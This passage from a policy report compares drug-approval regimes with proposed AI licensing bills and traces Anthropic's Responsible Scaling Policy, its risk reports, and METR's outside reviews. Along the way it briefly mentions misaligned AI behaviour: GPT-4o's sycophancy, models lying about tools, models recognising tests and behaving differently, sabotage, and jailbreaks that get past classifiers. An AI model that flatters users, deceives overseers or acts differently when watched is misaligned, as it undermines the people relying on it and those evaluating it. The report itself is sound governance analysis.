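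The authorisation lists the missing studies as "specific obligations", with dates, and lasts one year. To keep it, the company must apply for renewal at least six months before it expires and report on each obligation. The agency can then recommend renewal, add or change obligations, or recommend against renewal. Once the company has met all the obligations, it can get a standard authorisation, which initially lasts five years. The Commission can fine a company up to 5% of its EU turnover for breaking its obligations.

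The main difference from the American system is that EU permission expires after a year unless the company applies to renew it, whereas a drug in the US stays on sale until the FDA starts a withdrawal, which takes staff and political will. The difference is smaller in practice, because a company that applies on time can keep selling while the EU regulators decide. But the regulator still has to review the file every year, and a company that has done nothing has to explain why. Developers replace AI models within months, so a rule meant to have this effect on them would need a term much shorter than a year.

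### The case for licensing AI models

A licence requires the company to produce evidence to keep selling, whereas without one somebody else has to show that the product does harm, usually with data the company holds. In April 2025, OpenAI had the best view of GPT-4o's behaviour and was also the only party that could decide how to respond to it. A regulator could have set the terms before launch, when neither side knew whether they would be expensive. Lawsuits afterwards are a poor substitute where the harm could be more than any company could pay for.

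Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that a company's own testers tend to scope their tests to confirm that a model is ready, because the company wants to release it. Aviation, medicine and financial auditing all have outside checks for this reason. A conditional licence also suits harms that develop slowly, such as emotional dependency, better than a single decision at launch does.

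Governments may also intervene without a licensing law, but less predictably. Five Democratic senators complained in August 2026 about the Trump administration's "haphazard responses" to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, Sen. Mark Warner's office). The White House had a framework for reviewing models before release, but it was voluntary, and the senators could not tell what standard officials used to judge a model's risk. Williams and Scurrell describe how developers released, suspended and re-released models in mid-2026 with no independent evaluator able to contest the decisions. Under a licensing law, a company would at least know what it had to show and could appeal.

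*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed safety standards, registration and reporting for the most capable models, and discussed licences as a way to enforce them. Carpenter and Ezell were more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), which defines approval regulation as making a licence depend on the results of required experiments. They found that a simple copy of it would fit AI badly, because it is hard to define the product, put probabilities on the harms, and say which of the many companies involved is responsible. They thought better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could reduce these problems.

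In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent evaluation. Anthropic, a large developer, had made a similar proposal in June 2026. It called on Congress to require independent testing and to give the government power to block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks, Quartz (2026) reported. The proposal would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. Companies may have commercial reasons to support rules that they can afford to follow.

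### Authorisation for a use

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, argue that an authority should authorise particular uses of a model, never the model in general. Their title refers to the view that nobody should deploy AI in sensitive fields until researchers can explain how it works inside. They point out that hospitals rely on exams, supervised practice, monitoring of results, liability and the power to revoke a surgeon's licence, without demanding a theory of the surgeon's brain.

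They argue for licensing by use because models are much better at some tasks than others. They cite a field experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer on one beyond its abilities. General approval would have allowed the use of AI on that task too, while a general ban would have lost the benefit on the others.

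Each authorisation would need six things:

- a defined domain, with logs showing what share of real use falls inside it;
- outputs that somebody can check;
- statistically valid monitoring after release;
- a named party who is responsible;
- a way for affected people to get reasons and appeal;
- triggers for restricting or withdrawing the system, with a named decision-maker and a record of how long action takes after a breach.

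An assessor scores each of the six items 1 if it is present and well documented and 0 otherwise, and the system's overall score is the lowest of the six. A hospital system with excellent accuracy but no plan for withdrawal therefore gets 0. Passing makes a system eligible, but the authority can still refuse it. The last item on the list is close to a trigger threshold as this report defines it, though the paper proposes no actual thresholds.

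The rule would be much stricter than current practice. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 FDA-approved AI medical devices, which found a prospective study for post-release monitoring in the documents of only 62. If the documents are complete, the other 630 would fail. Konrad and colleagues also rate the existing rules for five fields, including medicine, credit and criminal justice, and every field gets the lowest grade on at least one of the six. This could mean that regulators have been lax for years, or that it is too harsh to let one weakness cancel everything else. The paper argues for a position and reports no trial of the scheme that would help decide between these explanations.

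### The bills in Congress

Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the oldest of the current Senate bills, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in September 2025. It covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. Nobody could deploy such a system without taking part. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, so a ten-day violation would cost at least as much as the maximum fine under the 2007 drug law.

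A developer that takes part can release its model whatever the tests find. The bill would give the department 360 days to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including certification and licensing requirements. The threshold could also become outdated, because developers may be able to build equally dangerous models with less computing power as training becomes more efficient. The department could change the definition only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it.

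Democrat Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, from July 2026, instead defines the models it would cover by their capability to perform, as they are or after modification, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. A new board would determine which capabilities qualify. The developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release, and enter the model in a public register. Following the security advice it receives in response would be voluntary.

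A developer that released a model without NSA review would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. But the Attorney General would first have to give it seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. A developer could apparently release a model without review, take these steps only after receiving the Attorney General's letter, and pay nothing. If it had published the weights for anyone to download, it couldn't really withdraw the model.

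A third proposal would go further by letting the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Senate majority leader John Thune, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were drafting the bill in September, according to a Reuters report described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. The bill would also require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and it would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing over who would run the tests.

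| Scheme | Who reviews | Can the reviewer refuse release? | Main duties after release | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US accelerated approval | FDA | Yes | Confirmatory trial, reports every 180 days | Withdrawal |
| EU conditional authorisation | European Medicines Agency, then the Commission | Yes | Specific obligations, yearly renewal | No renewal, or a fine |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | Only if the developer won't take part | Hand over materials on request | At least $1 million a day |
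| Warner's July bill | NSA | No | None tied to the test results | At least $100,000 a day, after a chance to comply |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Undecided | Yes, subject to the courts | Not published | Not published |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and Warner's July bill would both require developers to let the government test a model. Neither would create a deployment condition, because both lack two things that the drug laws have: a limit that the released product must stay within, and an action that follows a breach.

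Progress stalled in the autumn. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote in mid-September, after AI agents had hacked public websites and staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had issued public warnings. But House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before a recess lasting past the election, and President Trump dismissed the danger as a "hoax", according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Everett and Gold (2026) reported on 29 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the talks between Cruz and Klobuchar were at a standstill. Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the new Congress.

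The same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) reports that the bill would set up a safety board under the Commerce Department and require developers to share new models with the government before release. Cruz also chairs the Commerce Committee, where the Hawley–Blumenthal bill sits. Warner's July bill is there too, according to the entry *S. 5061 (119th)* in PolicySoup's online legislation tracker. Congress therefore went into the November elections without passing any of these bills.

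Other bills were further from passing or less specific. Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan were promoting the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a broad bill on federal oversight of the most advanced models.

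### Where the drug analogy is weak

A drug remains the same molecule for as long as it is sold, but a developer can change a model's behaviour overnight. In April 2025, OpenAI did so twice in a week with GPT-4o, first by mistake and then to fix it. Requiring a new approval for every change would have delayed the fix too, while requiring none would let a developer get approval for one model and soon sell a different one. Warner's July bill does not specify when an updated model counts as a new one, so it is unclear how the bill would have applied to the April update.

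Drug regulators have rules for changes after approval, because drug companies change their factories, suppliers and formulas all the time. The FDA sorts these changes by risk. Major ones need approval first, moderate ones need notice, and minor ones go into an annual report. The statute that reformed accelerated approval in 2022 also lets the FDA approve a medical device together with a plan for future changes to it. Companies, including makers of medical AI, can then update the device without a new application if they stay within the plan. A similar plan for a chatbot might allow safety fixes and rollbacks immediately, require the developer to rerun the frozen measurement procedure after any retraining, and send the model back to the regulator if it gains a new tool, such as control of a user's computer. Retraining is the difficult category, because even a small amount can change the model's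 behaviour in ways nobody intended.

The FDA also approves a drug for a defined use, stated on its label, while people use the same chatbot for homework, legal advice and companionship. Konrad and colleagues reply that training a model for general use doesn't imply permission for every use. Whoever deploys the model in a hospital or a bank would apply for approval of that use, and the same model could be allowed to draft letters but barred from diagnosing patients on its own. If anyone can download the model, whoever builds it into a consequential service would have to apply.

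Licensing by use works well for a bank or a hospital. It works less well for ChatGPT, where the developer is also the deployer and users decide from one minute to the next what the product is for. Medicine has the same gap, since doctors may legally prescribe a drug for purposes that the FDA never approved, but there a doctor decides whether the patient should get the drug. Licences by use also do little to stop someone who wants to make a pathogen and won't declare that purpose. To address that danger, the regulator has to assess the model itself, as the Senate bills try to do. A serious scheme would probably need both kinds of licence.

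The analogy may be weakest on what outcome to measure. A cancer trial can count deaths, but it is much less clear what a confirmatory trial for a chatbot should count. For something like lying about tools, the rate of the behaviour in live traffic is a reasonable candidate. A test score before release is in effect a surrogate endpoint, and the regulator would be relying on it to predict what happens in use. The FDA can check whether shrinking tumours went with longer lives for earlier drugs, while AI regulators have much less of that history. Models can also often tell a test from real use, as Konrad and colleagues note, and may behave differently as a result, whereas a tumour does not shrink more because it is in a trial. For catastrophic misuse, there may be no acceptable confirmatory trial, because it would have to wait for the disasters it is meant to count.

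Releasing a product before confirmatory testing is complete suits problems like sycophancy, where early harm is limited and the regulator can reverse the decision, but not dangerous capabilities or models whose weights anyone can download.

### Capacity and delay

A regulator can enforce only what its staff can check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposed framework that would require developers to submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, before release. The center could not block a model, and the developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would constrain developers only in proportion to the center's capacity. It also criticised the framework for leaving "severe risk" undefined, and noted that four years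 after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, "reportable incident" still had no settled definition.

Suppose an agency can finish four reviews a month and developers submit ten models a month. If developers may release a model once the review deadline passes, six of the ten go out unreviewed. If they have to wait for the review, the queue grows by six a month, and after a year it holds 72 models, or 18 months of work. Neither result is acceptable, so the scheme has to cover few enough models for the available staff to review. This is one reason Anthropic's proposal includes thresholds for computing power and revenue. Charging developers for reviews would also help. Drug companies' fees already pay for much of the FDA's reviewing, though critics worry that an agency may grow too friendly with the companies that fund it.

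Private evaluators could take over some of the testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* would allow this gradually, as a market for such services develops, but only by government-approved evaluators. The government would always keep the authority to act if the evaluators failed. It is also unsettled which agency should hold that authority. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that the Department of Energy has supercomputers and experience with national security research, but predicts that civil liberties groups and industry will question why an energy agency should decide which AI products reach the market.

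Opponents mostly object to the delay. Solender reports that Johnson warned against "overly burdensome" rules that would stifle American innovation. The FDA aims to review a standard new drug within ten months of accepting the application, and a priority drug within six. At that pace, a developer might finish its next model before the regulator had cleared the last one. Warner's 21-day wait would disrupt developers much less, particularly if it overlapped with their own testing.

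Delay can also make users less safe. GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o in early live traffic, so each month of review would have kept users on the more sycophantic model. Drug regulators face the same problem when an old treatment is more dangerous than the new one awaiting approval, and they created accelerated approval in response. An AI regulator could similarly approve a replacement quickly if it did better than the current model on the frozen measures, with the remaining tests due by a fixed date. This faster route would have to exclude any model with a dangerous new capability, even if it were less sycophantic.

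## Company commitments with fixed triggers, and the case for risk reports instead

Where no regulator sets conditions for a model, its developer can set its own. Developers do this for severe risks in their safety frameworks, and the best known is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Until February 2026, that policy relied on fixed triggers. If a model reached a certain capability, certain safeguards had to be in place, and Anthropic would stop developing and releasing models until they were. Anthropic then withdrew the promise to stop and began publishing regular risk reports, which assess the dangers of its models and explain why it is going ahead. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped devise the fixed triggers, led the change.

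### A tripwire for weapons advice

Karnofsky argued for fixed triggers in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. He called these rules if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. A company can adopt such a rule voluntarily, or a regulator can impose it.

His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. A model might one day replace an expert adviser, which would greatly increase the number of people able to build such a weapon. The "if" in his example is a tripwire capability, the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

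The "then" sets two conditions. The developer may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. It may store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. A developer that can't meet both conditions must not deploy the model or even keep it. In practice, it would have to pause development once a model came close to the tripwire.

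Fixed triggers appeal partly because people who disagree about the danger can accept the same rule. Someone who expects dangerous models next year can expect safeguards then, while someone who never expects them agrees to little more than some testing. The rule also gives a company a date to work towards, if it can predict when its models will reach the tripwire.

The hard part is finding out whether a model has reached it. Ideally, researchers would give people with no relevant expertise some money, basic equipment and the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment. Karnofsky described several substitutes:

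- Volunteers do similar laboratory work with a harmless organism. This is slow and expensive.
- A human expert plays the part of the model in a chat with volunteers. Researchers see where the advice helps most and turn the transcripts into automatic tests.
- Testers ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. Most tests in 2024 were of this kind.

A model that does badly on the cheap question sets probably can't guide somebody through building a weapon, because answering questions is easier than giving that guidance. A model that does well may or may not be able to. Developers could rely on question sets while models were failing them, but a developer whose model passes has to pay for the slower studies or make a judgement. Karnofsky suggested a buffer, requiring safeguards when tests show a model getting near the tripwire. That reduces the chance of acting too late, but it also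 means that safeguards will usually be required before anyone can show that the model is dangerous.

### Anthropic's first policy and the trigger of May 2025

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories, with stricter safeguards at each level. The early rules required Anthropic to test its models every three months and to leave a buffer below each danger level equal to a sixfold increase in scale.

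Anthropic (2026) lists on its policy updates page where it fell short in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late because its teams were improving their methods. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. In one field, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, which Anthropic did not know how to measure with confidence. The company judged that these shortcomings posed little risk to safety.

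The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that version 2.0, from October 2024, extended the interval to six months and removed the numerical buffer. It also replaced tests chosen in advance with a duty to argue that each model was far enough from the thresholds. Anthropic's reason was that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. As a result, outsiders could no longer rerun a fixed test to see whether the company had passed.

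The duty to argue did have one useful effect. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood in spring 2025, the company could deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds, or if it had crossed one and the stricter safeguards were working. In May 2025, as Anthropic prepared to release Claude Opus 4, it could no longer make a good enough case that the model was far enough below the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, so it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards, although it had no proof that the model was dangerous. These safeguards included classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), limits on who could get an exemption from the screening, and tighter security for the weights.

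This is the best evidence that a voluntary trigger can work. Anthropic had required itself to show that a model was safe, so when it was in doubt, it added protection. OpenAI made a similar choice when it treated GPT-5 as "High" in biology without definitive evidence. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, believes that its models would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) without something like the policy. The classifiers annoyed customers and needed work from many teams with other priorities, and a public commitment gave those teams a shared reason to cooperate.

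Anthropic also narrowed the standard before it had to meet it. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May, eight days before the safeguards did. ASL-3 security already did not have to stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the new version extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users jailbreaking the model, and that the few employees able to steal it made little difference to the risk. The argument is reasonable, but an auditor using the April text would have had to apply a stricter test.

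### How specific the frameworks are

Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks since 2023, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have also built on these frameworks.

Most of the frameworks are vague by the standards of other dangerous industries. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (December 2025), scored twelve of them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost no company gave a number for the risk it would tolerate or a capability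 level at which it would pause development. Without a tolerated level of risk, a company has nothing to compare its measurements with, however careful they are. The scores are for documents, so they don't show how carefully any company behaves.

Karnofsky's paper for the Carnegie Endowment describes the 2024 frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if the risk was "high" or lower. Google DeepMind listed dangerous capability levels and possible safeguards, but decided case by case which safeguards to apply. Both companies revised their frameworks in 2025. OpenAI used two levels, requiring safeguards before release at "High" and also during development at "Critical". Google DeepMind recommended a security level for each capability. Both companies also allowed themselves to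 do less if competitors did not take similar precautions.

Anthropic had such a clause too. Williams and Freund explain that in 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic also pressed the US government to act. The pause commitment was therefore conditional well before Anthropic dropped it.

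### The argument against costly triggers

The May 2025 safeguards were expensive but achievable, while those required at the higher thresholds may not have been achievable. These thresholds covered more advanced weapons work and the automation of AI research, and people at Anthropic generally understood them to require protection against theft by states. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he saw no plausible way to achieve that protection in the two years or so that might remain, short of pausing development, perhaps for years.

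That made it very hard to admit that a model had crossed one of these thresholds. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track to be good enough. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions, but he wished the pressure were not there.

A simple calculation shows why the size of the consequence matters. Suppose there is a probability p that a model has crossed a threshold. Declaring this costs the company C, and failing to declare a real crossing would eventually cost it H, in lost reputation and lawsuits. A company that considered only its own interests would declare when

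$$p \times H > C$$

Suppose H is $1 billion. If declaring a crossing requires safeguards that cost $100 million, the company declares once it thinks a crossing is 10% likely. If it requires a pause that costs $900 million, the company waits until it is 90% sure. If the pause costs more than $1 billion, the company never declares, however good the evidence. Real companies have other motives, but higher costs still push them to declare later or not at all.

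The evidence was also weak enough that such pressure could influence the conclusions. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out had become "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold.

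Karnofsky expected this uncertainty to last. More than nine months after the May 2025 decision, and after a well-funded randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk from chemical and biological weapons was high. He described a grey zone in which a company can no longer show that its model is safe but can't persuade anyone else that it is dangerous. A company that paused there would appear to be raising a false alarm, and he thought at least some competitors would take advantage of the pause. In a remark to TIME quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive similarly said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

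These two arguments call for different remedies. The point about competitors supports regulation, because a rule that bound every developer would remove that concern. The point about pressure is mostly an argument against letting a company judge whether its own trigger has been met. If an independent auditor decided whether a model had crossed the threshold, the consequences for the company would influence the decision less. They would still have some influence, because the auditor would depend on tests and documents that the company's staff had prepared.

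### What version 3 requires

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic had revised it four times by July. It separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks every developer should do. The table summarises version 3.4.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as those of May 2025 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
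| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons | Extend those safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security against state-level theft |
| Being able to commit sabotage in high-stakes settings | Describe the models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring in risk reports | A strong argument that models won't carry out such sabotage |
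| Automating AI research or greatly speeding it up | Research into better security, logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments, better attack testing and risk reports with outside review | Strong arguments covering state-backed thieves, malicious insiders (including the chief executive) and the models' own goals |

Anthropic still promises to delay development or release in two situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model that meets the fourth threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong safety case and Anthropic's own precautions are weaker. Anthropic decides whether either situation has arisen. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strict requirements that it could relax if others were lax, and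 now starts with looser ones that it will tighten if others are strict or if it has a clear lead.

In place of the pause commitment, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Anthropic must present its evidence and safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. If it thinks the risk from the whole industry is high but goes ahead largely because its own models add little to it, it also needs approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who help choose the board.

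The August 2026 risk report ran to 186 pages. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, such as that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes, and includes a review of the assessment by Claude. A reader who disagrees can at least find the claim to dispute, which was rarely possible when a company stated only that a model was below a threshold.

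Anthropic also maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to find jailbreaks of its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set a target date of 1 January 2027 and met the goal on 6 October 2026. It compared its automated system with bounties it had run from April to September. The goal has some parts of a deployment condition, namely a measurable quantity and a deadline, but it lacks an outside checker and a sanction.

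Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of a risk report only if it both covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated research threshold, and is redacted so heavily that a reader could not judge its conclusions. Since version 3.2, the Trust can request a review in other cases, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August edition. When a review is compulsory, the reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see nearly everything, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

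### A promise that its author can rewrite

Critics of the change were more troubled by the withdrawal of the old promise than by the new documents. One of them, commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's defence of the rewrite, recalled being told by Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses to the mast. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists commitments that Anthropic abandoned, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous, and asks how much the company had benefited from people relying on them. Employees may have chosen Anthropic, and policymakers may have trusted it, partly because of a promise that it later withdrew.

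Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had said so. He accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding, and took much of the responsibility for the change himself. He thought keeping the promise until it became inconvenient would have been worse, because other developers would have learned that companies drop such promises as soon as they matter.

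That doesn't answer the critics' main point, which is that Anthropic can change its policy at any time without anyone else's consent. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company may publish a change as late as the day it takes effect. It has issued nine versions of the policy in less than three years, five of them in 2026. Some revisions made the policy stricter or clearer, and version 3.2 gave the Trust new powers. But a condition that one party can change alone is closer to a statement of current intentions than to a binding commitment. People can still hold the company to it by embarrassing the company or resigning, and the safeguards of May 2025 depended on those pressures.

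Williams and Freund had mixed views of the rewrite. They disliked it at first, mainly because dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises and leave out the new reports. But they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they thought it better to admit this than to retain a promise the company would not follow. They welcomed the coverage of internal models, which can be dangerous before any customer uses them. Their main remaining complaint was that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". They suggested some commitments that would have been easy to add, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

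### The August report and the November threshold

The first real test of risk reports concerned the speed of AI research. Under version 3.4, models cross the automated research threshold if they can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They also cross it if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier rate and AI itself is plausibly a substantial cause.

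Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years' progress is therefore an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only triples, algorithmic efficiency has to improve 27-fold in the year, which is three normal years' worth of progress.

Researchers would have to speed up by even more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) takes into account that finding better algorithms requires computing power for experiments as well as people's work. If the two matter equally, making discoveries two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much work. Because the easiest discoveries come first, she puts the figure at about ten, though she is very uncertain. A laboratory whose staff had become twice as productive would therefore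 be well short of the threshold. Version 3.0 could have meant either kind of doubling, but version 3.1 ruled out the one based on productivity.

Version 3.4 made another clarification on 8 July: Anthropic would not count the threshold as met if AI was greatly speeding up research but other factors were slowing it down, so that overall progress stayed level. This is logical, since the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. The clarification also excluded one way of crossing the threshold, five weeks before Anthropic published a report on whether it had done so.

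In that report, published on 14 August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. It acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, but did not yet believe that AI had doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The best tests of the relevant skills were no longer much help because models had reached the top of the scale.

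METR, a non-profit evaluator that had worked with Karnofsky on the original idea of these policies, partly disagreed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If so, the August report understated how far AI was accelerating the research.

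This was METR's second disagreement with Anthropic on the subject. In May, METR (2026) had found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of people who used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample, questions and framing. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

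METR estimated that capabilities had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's threshold is 2, so a company could cite that range either to declare or to deny a crossing. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read the published findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

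Readers outside Anthropic can't check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is a serious concern, since publishing the methods could speed up the race that the policy is meant to make safer. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted material. But its reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the continuing speed-up were redacted, so the public has to trust METR on the second half of the threshold.

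Earlier reviewers had worked on weaker terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic used neither power, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions. An evaluator who knows about a veto may still write more cautiously. How much access an outsider needs is part of the larger question of how to verify claims about deployed models.

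Anthropic changed its position within days of METR's assessment. It had written in its IPO documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold because of the progress it expected from future models. Zinner argues that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's overall research.

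They do, however, expose a gap in the rules. Anthropic must obtain outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model, which it defines as one it concludes has crossed the threshold. After 10 November the threshold had been met by Anthropic's own account, but the company had not attributed the crossing to Mythos 5.2. It is therefore unclear whether a heavily redacted report on that model would require a review. Drafters could close the gap by starting the duty when the company declares the threshold met, whichever model is responsible.

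Under version 2.2, the same finding would have mattered much more. The new threshold is close to what Anthropic used to call AI R&D-5, which people at the company understood to require protection against state attackers. Anthropic would have had to provide that protection, pause, or invoke its escape clause. Under version 3.4, the declaration mainly made the company's existing plans for security, logging and testing more urgent.

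On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had nonetheless stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced this partial pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still called stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but argued that developers should slow down and proposed legislation that would include speed limits on self-improvement. Supporters of flexible policies can point out that Anthropic held back without a trigger forcing it to. But a company that pauses at its own discretion can also resume when it chooses, and users of the policy could not predict either decision from its text.

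Risk reports revealed some facts that a simple trigger would have left hidden. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap it had not noticed earlier in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. The company then raised its assessment of the past risk. The May 2025 trigger had required the safeguards but did not ensure that anyone would notice when part of them stopped working.

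### Testing whether triggers distort measurement

Karnofsky's claim that triggers with burdensome consequences distort a company's judgement is plausible, but it rests mainly on what he saw inside one company. The public record contains few cases. A trigger with manageable consequences fired early, in May 2025. Anthropic replaced a more demanding one, AI R&D-4, while it was struggling to rule out that a model had crossed it. Both events fit his account, but they also fit the simpler explanation that research ability is harder to measure than knowledge of biology.

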